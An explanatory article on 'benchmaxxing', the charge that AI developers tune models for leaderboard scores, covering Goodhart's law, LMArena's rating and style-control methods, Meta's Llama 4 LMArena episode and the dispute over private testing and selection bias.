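# Benchmaxxing: the charge that AI models are tuned for leaderboards over real use

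## What the charge says and what would prove it

"Benchmaxxing" is an informal and usually hostile word for tuning or choosing an AI model so that it scores higher on tests than its usefulness warrants. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores. The charge became prominent in April 2025, when Meta advertised a leaderboard score earned by a version of its Llama 4 model that it had not released. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, a talk to software engineers, Heiner (2026) says the accusation usually arises when a company announces a model with impressive charts, people try it and find that it falls short, and they conclude that the company trained for the charts.

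### Why companies publish scores

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato, Noroozian and colleagues, 2025) explains that benchmarks are cheap and quick, so developers can run them throughout development to track a model's progress and find its weaknesses. Once models are released, customers choose between them partly by their scores, which makes benchmarks "an important lever for marketing", according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

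*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned in their 2025 release announcements, and found 231 across 139 releases. Most of these don't allow a comparison between companies, because 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases.

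Companies also differ over what the same test measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements described it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers helped write 36 of the benchmarks on which they then evaluated their own models. Companies also kept citing benchmarks with known errors. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report.

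Baack and colleagues document the motive for benchmaxxing, but their evidence is about how companies present their models. They read press releases and blog posts, which don't reveal how a company trained its model, and choosing flattering tests after training doesn't change the model.

People other than customers use the scores too. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, criticizes the World Economic Forum for inferring from benchmark results that language models had overtaken humans at various cognitive tasks. The computer scientists who took part in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards but still used them as "weak priors" for narrowing down a field with too many models to try. Baack and colleagues chose their 11 developers partly by performance on the leaderboard now at the centre of the dispute.

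### Where the word comes from

The suffix "-maxxing" spread from incel forums, where men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate discussed "looksmaxxing", or making oneself as attractive as possible. *Maxxed to the max*, in the language newsletter Fritinancy, dates "looksmaxxing" to 2014 or earlier. By January 2025 the suffix was common enough for the American Dialect Society to nominate it as the most creative word of 2024.

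It is unclear who first attached "-maxxing" to "benchmark". On 4 August 2025, Andrew Lamb defined the term on X as adding "specific optimizations that only impact benchmark results". O'Toole (2026), in *-maxxing*, later passed the post on to the Society's mailing list. Lamb wrote it as a dictionary entry, which suggests that the word was already in use. The oldest quotations in Wiktionary's entry for "benchmaxx" date only from December 2025, but a glossary entry by the firm Envisioning, *Benchmaxxing* (2026), dates the word to 2024.

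### How LMArena turns votes into a rating

Much of the argument concerns LMArena, a site that began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Each comparison is called a battle. There is no answer key, and people simply decide which model they like better, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* puts it.

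LMArena computes its ratings, the Arena scores, with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. The method assigns each model a strength, β, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

P(A beats B) = e^β(A) / (e^β(A) + e^β(B)).

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. The last step rescales the strengths to the kind of points familiar from chess, which is why news reports speak of an "Elo score". On that scale, if one model leads another by d points,

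P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their battles, excluding ties, because 1/(1 + 10^(-100/400)) is about 0.64. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them.

An Arena score thus summarizes which answers visitors preferred on the questions they happened to ask. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. A visitor who votes without checking the facts or running the code can easily prefer the less useful answer.

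### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law describes the general problem with proxies. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes. For benchmarks, this means that a score is informative while it rises and falls with the underlying ability, and that aiming at the score tends to weaken that link.

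In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. They call the true goal G and the measure M, and ask what happens to G when someone selects for high M.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. On a leaderboard, for example, a model may come first among near-equals because the questions happened to suit it. If usefulness and noise are both normally distributed, and the variance of usefulness is four times that of noise, a model that scores 50 points above average can be expected to be only 40 points above average in usefulness. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this effect occurs with every inexact measure.

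In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extreme. For example, a knowledge test may separate weak models from good ones until the top models can gain more points only by matching mistakes in the answer key.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. On a leaderboard, a company could train its model to pad its answers and win votes from visitors who mistake length for substance.

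In the adversarial variant, a second party influences the measure to serve its own goals. For example, a leaderboard's operator may want an accurate ranking, while a company that wants publicity enters a version of its model built to please voters.

A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for benchmaxxing because regressional error can arise just from picking the top scorer, even if no one trained for the test. A score can therefore overstate the ability of a model whose makers did nothing wrong.

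### Three claims inside one accusation

Definitions of benchmaxxing differ on how much harm it involves. Lamb's covers changes that help on the benchmark and nowhere else. Envisioning's adds that the practice often comes "at the expense of general capability". *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, allows that tuning for a public test may be irrelevant to real transcription or may damage it. The charge can be split into three claims.

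1. Aim: the company tuned or chose the model with the test in view.
2. Overstatement: the score is higher than the model's usefulness warrants.
3. Harm: aiming at the test made the model worse for its users.

The claim that a company aimed at a test is a claim about its conduct. Evidence for it includes training data built to mimic the test and statements from people at the company. Willison (2025), for example, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's admission that Meta's team found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Llama 4 for the top of LMArena. It counts against the claim if the company finished training before anyone had written the test or described its format. A good deal of fitting is only half-deliberate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls one form "adaptive overfitting." A team that tries fifty training settings and keeps whichever scores best on the test has fitted its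 model to that test, even without training on any of its questions.

Showing that a score overstates a model's ability requires comparing it with another measure of the same ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites an experiment by Bi and colleagues, who added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. Its results on multiple-choice benchmarks rose by more than 10 percentage points, but its results on TriviaQA, which asks general questions without listing options, did not change. The model had most likely learned the format and little else. The speech-recognition study instead used recordings from which the benchmark's official transcript could not be uniquely determined. Many of the highest-scoring models tended to reproduce the official wording even where the audio contradicted it.

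If a model keeps its lead on newly written questions or in users' own work, that is evidence against the claim that its benchmark scores overstate its ability. If every company's scores are inflated by ten points, the ranking is still right, so an accusation against one company requires evidence that its scores are more inflated than its competitors'.

Harm is the hardest of the three to prove, because it requires a comparison with the same model without the tuning. The best evidence would come from taking two versions of one model, tuning only one for the test, and trying both on the work that users do. If users did worse with the tuned version, that would support the claim, while equal or better results would count against it. User disappointment alone doesn't show harm, since a model with an inflated score disappoints people just as much when its abilities are otherwise unchanged. Fodor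 reports research in which fine-tuning (further training) on some benchmarks lowered performance on others. That shows tuning can have drawbacks, but a lower score on another benchmark doesn't necessarily mean a worse product. The speech-recognition models provide some evidence against harm, because a fairly narrow range of inputs triggered the bad behaviour, and the models mostly transcribed what was in the audio when the material was unlike the benchmark's.

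Harm can also have a looser meaning. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) complains that a fixation on benchmarks leaves important abilities undervalued when they are hard to measure. A company might have built a better model with the same effort, but nobody can test a model that the company didn't build.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish mathematically between cases that resemble overstatement and harm. Pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal under their "weak" Goodhart's law and harmful under their "strong" one. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. Long tails in the distribution of discrepancies favour the harmful case. The general law therefore cannot settle whether chasing a particular leaderboard damages models, and each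 case has to be examined directly.

### What benchmaxxing is not

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is closely related to benchmaxxing. It can happen by accident, when a company collects web pages that include the test. Deliberate contamination is the crudest form of benchmaxxing, but a model can also be benchmaxxed without contamination, as the fifty training settings show. Passing a contamination check is therefore a limited defence against the charge. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025) treats contamination as one of several ways in which models solve benchmarks without showing that they would be useful.

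Submitting a different model from the one on sale is a fault of disclosure. The score may be accurate for the version tested, and the remedy is to test the version customers get. This fault can overlap with tuning for leaderboards over real use, as it may when a company builds a special version for the leaderboard.

A benchmark can also be too easy. Once all the leading models score close to the maximum, their scores no longer show which is better, whether or not any of them were tuned for the test.

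Another case is ordinary improvement measured by a good test. The newsletter post *What does your benchmark actually measure?* predicts that developers and models will find the simplest way to raise any score, and advises benchmark builders to work out in advance what that way is. If the simplest way is to get better at the job, aiming at the test does no harm.

In a borderline case, a company might train its model on thousands of bug-fixing tasks that resemble a coding benchmark and raise its score by 20 points. On fresh bugs of similar difficulty, from unrelated software projects, the model improves by 12 points, and programmers prefer it to its predecessor. The company clearly aimed at the test, and the score overstates the improvement by about 8 points, but the claim of harm fails, at least for programmers. Only those 8 points count as benchmaxxing. If the model had also gained 20 points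 on the fresh bugs, only the part of the charge about the company's aim would still hold. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores code-review tools by whether developers act on their suggestions, acknowledges that the most sophisticated way to game it would be to make better suggestions, which is "indistinguishable from legitimate improvement".

Even then, the comparison with a rival could mislead, because an equally capable rival without such practice might score lower. An evaluator can check by giving both models the same practice before the test and measuring how much of the lead remains.

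## The Llama 4 version that Meta entered on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on LMArena and released a different version to the public. Having both versions nearly allows the comparison needed to support a claim that such tuning does harm.

### From second place to 32nd

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Meta called Maverick its "product workhorse model" for chat in its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). It also advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which put that version second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

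In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) first reported that Maverick stood second on the leaderboard. He later added a correction saying that he had missed the word "experimental" and that the second-place version was not the one Meta had released. Other people noticed the difference when they used the models. The Maverick they downloaded or reached through a hosting company behaved quite unlike the one on LMArena, even with the system prompt Meta recommended.

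LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It published more than 2,000 of the tuned version's battles, with the questions, answers and votes. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to appeal to human voters. It added that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena said it was updating its policies to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations" and promised to rank the released version as well.

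By 12 April the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch reported in *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* that older competitors such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked above it.

Many models on LMArena have nearly the same rating, so readers can infer little from a fall of thirty places about how often one model beats another. Even if the released version were rated 150 points below the tuned one, visitors should still prefer its answer in about three of every ten battles between them, excluding ties.

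The released model's 32nd place does not show that it was poor, either. The Decoder pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's most widely used models, on the same leaderboard. The two Llama 4 ranks show how much better the tuned version did with LMArena's voters, but not whether those voters were picking the more useful answers.

### What visitors voted for

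The published battles let outsiders measure how the two versions differed. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) took the tuned version's answers and put the same questions to the released version. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. On their scale of −1 to 1, a score of 0.97 for wordiness means that the tuned version gave the wordier answer in at least 97% of the pairs.

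They also examined 10,000 ordinary conversations from the site, from June to August 2024, and checked how each trait related to the visitors' votes. Here a score of 0.16 means, roughly, that answers with more of the trait won 16 percentage points more of the comparisons than they lost.

| Trait of the answer | Tuned version against released version | Visitors' votes in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.97 | 0.16 |
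| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| More formal | −0.37 | 0.03 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 | 0.07 |

The tuned version's answers were thus longer, more heavily formatted and much more enthusiastic. Visitors had clearly rewarded length. They had also rewarded structured formatting, such as headings and lists, which scored 0.17, the highest of the 40 traits. They had shown little interest in enthusiasm, with compliments on the user's question scoring only 0.02 and emoji zero. If Meta was aiming at the tastes of 2024, it made the tone much more enthusiastic than the votes justified, and it gave up some instruction-following, which visitors mildly liked.

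Visitors also seemed to favour factually correct answers, with a score of 0.11, but that finding is less reliable. Gemini agreed with human checkers about which answer was wordier 95% of the time, counting only the pairs in which both saw a difference. They agreed on factual correctness only 64% of the time.

The data-labelling company Surge AI is much more critical of LMArena's voters, arguing that they skim for two seconds and choose whatever looks impressive. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one comparison, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she says it when she arrives in Oz.

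Surge sells evaluation services that compete with LMArena, so it had a commercial reason to find the votes poor. The 52% figure also depends on Surge's own judgments about which answers were better. Taken literally, it means voters agreed with Surge about as often as they would have by chance. The cake pan example shows that visitors sometimes reward plain errors, but two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

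Carelessness may not be the whole explanation either. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke describes asking LMArena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. He got two long answers that broadly agreed but emphasized different points, and he could not tell which was better. He argues that it was easy to see that GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5, but once both models know more than the voter, the voter can judge mostly style. In a separate set of comparisons that Findeis and colleagues analysed, expert judges favoured wordier answers only a little less than non-experts did, with scores of about 0.31 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts.

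Goedecke also explains why a model can win votes and still have few admirers. People who ask a question only to compare two answers may be swayed by the longer one, while those with code to debug will end up using whichever model fixes it fastest.

### Adjusting the ratings for style

LMArena's operators had known about the problem since at least the summer of 2024. Visitors were ranking GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was clearly better. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced "style control", which estimates how much of a model's rating comes from the look of its answers.

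The method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^-(β(A) - β(B) + γz)),

where β is each model's strength, as before, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that visitors give to that difference. There is one such term for length and one each for headings, lists and bold text. A computer estimates all the strengths and weights together from the whole record of votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ for length rises, and models that write at length get less credit in β.

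For length, the calculation starts by dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. A further step then scales the result so that the weights of different features are comparable.

Length mattered far more than anything else, with a weight of 0.249. Lists came next at 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore probably a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more lists.

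After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On a set of harder questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. A version of GPT-4o remained first overall, so a model could top the leaderboard without relying on length.

Style control moved the tuned Maverick from second to fifth and lowered its rating from 1417 to 1307. That 110-point drop doesn't measure how much style had helped, because the adjustment also shifts the other models' ratings. The tuned version still ranked far above the released version, which was 32nd without style control, but the released version gave shorter answers and might also have climbed under the same adjustment.

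Part of the remaining advantage may have come from tone, which style control ignored. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the calculation. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones in 64% of battles, but that raw win rate doesn't separate tone from length. Once the calculation accounted for both, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The weight for emoji was very slightly negative. Grok-3 and the tuned Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

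Surge and Goedecke both say emoji help win votes, and the tuned Maverick used many, but neither analysis of the votes supports this claim. The emoji were more likely a by-product of the chatty style Meta had trained into the model than a cause of its success.

None of these adjustments can fully separate style from substance. Working through a maths problem step by step makes a model's answer longer and also more likely to be right, so style control may count some of the benefit of the reasoning as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could vary an answer's length independently of its quality.

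### Meta's defence and LeCun's account

Meta could point out that it had disclosed the special version, calling it "experimental" both in the announcement and in the model's name on LMArena. Heise noted that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. When The Verge asked about the episode, Meta replied that it experimented with all sorts of versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open one.

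This is a fair answer to the charge that Meta hid the version's existence, but a weaker one to the charge that Meta misled people. The announcement cited the score of 1417 as evidence of Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", and a customer would naturally assume that the performance and the cost belonged to the same model.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, writing that "we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to hosting companies, which had received the models as soon as they were ready and needed several days to set them up properly.

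There is some evidence for the hosting explanation. When Willison tried Scout through one service, it repeated broken phrases until it reached its length limit. Through another service, it followed his instructions but gave a very short answer. Some early test results were also too low because of faulty marking. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, had rejected multiple-choice answers worded "The best answer is A". After it began accepting them, Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

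But hosting can't explain the gap on LMArena, because Meta said it had entered a different version there. Al-Dahle's denial that Meta trained on test questions could be entirely true without answering the main complaint. LMArena's visitors write their own questions, so Meta could tune a model for the site without training it on any test.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a more damaging account in January 2026. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes his interview with the Financial Times, in which he said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization.

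LeCun was senior enough to know what had happened, but he did not lead the Llama 4 team. He had recently said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and he was leaving to start a company built on a different approach. His remarks may refer only to the LMArena episode, in which Meta used one version for the leaderboard and another for everything else. They could also mean that Meta switched versions between other tests, which would be much more serious, but they don't establish that.

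### A worse version and an undamaged one

The evidence that Meta aimed at the leaderboard is very strong. Zuckerberg admitted that his team had tuned a version of Llama 4 to rank at the top of LMArena, and Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before the launch.

It is nearly as clear that the 1417 score greatly overstated the ability of the Maverick that people could download, though it was a genuine record of how visitors voted on the tuned version. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes Willison, who called the score "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that received it.

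Accounts of the episode most often overstate the harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, gave one of the more careful readings as early as 7 April. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), he called the advertised LMArena results "fake" and described withholding the version behind them as "a major slight to Meta's community". He said he had seen many open models maximize their LMArena scores while destroying their performance on skills such as maths and code, and he left open whether the released Llama 4 models would turn out the same way.

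Yet Lambert found the released Maverick "quite smart", with a reasonable tone and solid evaluation scores. He thought the tuned version, which Meta had built to attract attention, was "tanking the technical reputation of the release" because its character was "juvenile" and it was the easiest version for people to find and talk to.

Lambert was also unhappy with Llama 4 for reasons unrelated to leaderboards. The models were too large for hobbyists and academics to run on their hardware. The licence was restrictive, while DeepSeek had released its latest model under a licence with almost no conditions. Meta had announced a major product on a Saturday, apparently in a hurry, and Lambert wondered whether it had panicked. People could have been disappointed by Llama 4 in April 2025 for any of these reasons, which is partly why the general disappointment is poor evidence of benchmaxxing.

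The tuned version was probably worse for practical work. According to Surge, it responded to "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emoji, and never answered the question. It was also somewhat less likely than the released version to follow a requested format, which matters to a developer whose program has to read the output. These faults would irritate users, but they don't show that the model had become worse at maths or programming. Outsiders could not test that because Meta never released it.

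The released version did not get that treatment, or at least did not show its most obvious effects. It was more concise and formal, and it did well in some independent tests. On Artificial Analysis's index it scored above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and level with GPT-4o after the marking correction, but below DeepSeek's V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which draws on a wide range of benchmarks, ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release.

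The released Maverick had a serious weakness with long documents, even though Meta had advertised as a headline feature that it could take in a million tokens at once. On Fiction.live's test of understanding long stories, it scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone who blames this on LMArena would have to explain how tuning a separate version to be chatty made the released one worse at following a story. Scout scored even lower on the same test, at 15.6%, and Meta had not advertised an LMArena score for it.

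## How much private testing can raise an Arena score

Meta tested many Llama models on LMArena before the launch, including the tuned Maverick. LMArena allows private testing, in which visitors vote on unreleased variants under code names and only the company learns the scores. A company that tests many variants and releases the top scorer tends to get an inflated score, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Statisticians call this overestimate selection bias.

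In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena's practices favoured a few large companies. They drew on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The paper made private testing a public controversy, and they later presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Both sides had something at stake. Many of the authors worked at Cohere, which builds language models and enters them on LMArena. In their account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting fewer battles than its proprietary competitors, and they complained to LMArena in November 2024. LMArena depends on people trusting its ratings. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin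 (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

### Counting the hidden variants

LMArena removes private battles from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues had to find the variants themselves. From January to March 2025, they used a program to collect 5,864 battles from the site. The program first asked both models in each battle who they were, and many of the hidden ones answered. A model code-named "kronus" identified itself 73 times as Llama, trained by Meta. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from an academic lab. A smaller search of LMArena's image-understanding leaderboard found 16 more from Meta.

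The method is approximate. LMArena's own experimental models gave OpenAI or Google as their developer, and 14 other models never gave a usable answer. The search also took place in the run-up to Llama 4, so it probably covered Meta's busiest period of testing. Because the answers identify only the company, some of the 27 models attributed to Meta may have been candidates for the smaller Scout, or for models that Meta never released.

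LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply. It said any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that large labs test more because they develop more models. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Cohere had never tested a private variant before and submitted at least four of the nine for the study.

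LMArena also denied having a secret policy, saying it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants. A small lab could apparently have read the old rules without realizing it could enter ten versions of its model.

### Two experiments on the live site

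Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' variants, so they entered some of Cohere's. First they submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice, under two names, without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1069 (+19/−23) and the other 1052 (+21/−22), with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. If these are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard error, or typical random error, of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But ordinary noise is enough to cause selection bias. A company that published only the 1069 score would have gained four places by luck.

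In the second test, the authors entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been serious candidates for release, and each slightly outperformed the other on some internal tests. They scored 1097 (+29/−25) and 1059 (+18/−23), and nine models ranked between them. A lead of 38 points corresponds to winning about 55% of battles. The true figure may be slightly higher for two such similar models, because visitors have only a few differences to judge. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as their ratings imply.

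The second gap is harder to explain by chance, though the margins of error still overlap slightly. Visitors probably did prefer one variant to the other, and much of the dispute between the authors and LMArena is about whether such a difference is bias.

### A worked example

The number of votes determines how much luck can add. When two equally good models meet, each vote is like a coin toss, and the standard error of a rating after n votes is roughly

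standard error = (400 / ln 10) × (2 / √n) ≈ 347 / √n.

Here 2/√n is the standard error of the Bradley-Terry strength β after n votes, and multiplying by 400/ln 10 converts it into Arena points. After 3,000 votes, it is about 6.3 points.

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant will look about 13 points better than it is. A model with a 13-point lead would be expected to win 52% of its battles.

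In practice, variants are rarely all equal. Suppose their true Arena scores, the scores they would get with unlimited votes, have a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the winner leads the average variant by about 42. Real differences account for 400/440, or 91%, of the variance in the measured scores, so about 38 of the 42 points are real and about 4 are luck. Luck adds less than it did among equal variants because real differences now mostly determine which variant wins.

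| Variants tested | Luck, if all are equally good | Winner's lead, if true scores vary by 20 | Real part of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. For 50 equally strong variants with 3,000 votes each, LMArena's simulation gave a bias of about 11 points, and the formula in the paper's appendix gives 18. That formula approximates the bias as √(2 ln N) standard deviations for N variants, which is too high when N is this small, so the table lists 14.

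The paper's much larger figures come from assuming that the variants differ, and the paper reports them inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the detailed description and the appendix give about 50 points from 20. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, disputes a third combination, 100 points from 20. The 50-point figure is the better supported of the two still in the paper, and the NeurIPS abstract gives neither.

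LMArena objected that the spread between variants was chosen arbitrarily and that this choice drove the result. The objection is sound. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27. The 20-point spread in the worked example is also an assumption. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two candidates makes a spread of about that size plausible, but a single pair can't establish it, and nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 variants differed.

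### What new votes remove

LMArena's other main argument is that selection bias fades, because visitors keep voting after a model's release and the new votes aren't biased towards it. If LMArena pools the old and new votes, a bias of 13 points from 3,000 private votes falls to 6.5 after 3,000 new votes and to about 1.3 after 27,000. But companies advertise their scores at launch, when the bias is largest.

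New votes remove only the points gained by luck, so the 38 real points remain. Singh and colleagues count these 38 points as part of their "bias" and point out that this bias never vanishes. LMArena replied that helping to select the best model "is part of a benchmark's job!"

LMArena has the stronger argument about the rating of a single model. If the company releases the winning variant unchanged, visitors will keep preferring it, and its score will be accurate. But private testing can mislead readers who compare companies. Singh and colleagues simulated a weaker family of models whose maker tests many variants and a stronger family whose maker enters only one, and found that the weaker family's best variant can finish ahead. The leaderboard would then rank those two models correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the weaker family's maker builds better models.

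LMArena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the problem that a company can choose that model by its score and leave the others unpublished.

Some selection bias would remain even if LMArena banned private testing, since the top scorers on any leaderboard tend to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that keeping the questions secret doesn't reduce this bias, because the cause is noise in the measurement. Private testing adds a round of selection that readers can't see.

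The statistics also don't show whether a model with a high Arena score is useful. The 38 points reflect a real preference among LMArena's visitors for the winning variant. Choosing that variant gives users a better model if the variants differ in how often their code works, but a wordier one if they differ mainly in answer length. In the second case, more votes would confirm that visitors prefer the longer answers but wouldn't show that those answers are more useful.

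The Decoder reports that LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for the preferences of millions of people. Since July 2026, LMArena has also ranked models by the factual accuracy of their answers, according to its *Product Changelog*. That ranking would add little if visitors' preferences already captured accuracy well.

### Training on visitors' questions

Private testing also gives a company data, because visitors send questions to each variant and a company that runs the variant on its own computers can keep them all. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of the site's questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on LMArena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

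Part of the imbalance arose because LMArena shows some models more often than others. The authors report that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 3.3% for the startup Reka. These figures also have selection bias, because each is the highest daily rate for any of a company's models in a sample of 100 to 200 battles. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

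Old questions are useful because visitors ask some of them again. Of the questions Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To find out how much such data might help, the authors gave three versions of a small Cohere model the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples drawn from LMArena battles. The rest covered instruction-following, other languages, maths and code. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions that visitors had asked on LMArena. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The authors also gave the three versions MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

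| Share of training examples from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper's abstract reports as a 112% relative gain. If LMArena's visitors had voted as GPT-4o did, the improvement would equal about 200 Arena points, far more than luck could add to the best of 27 variants.

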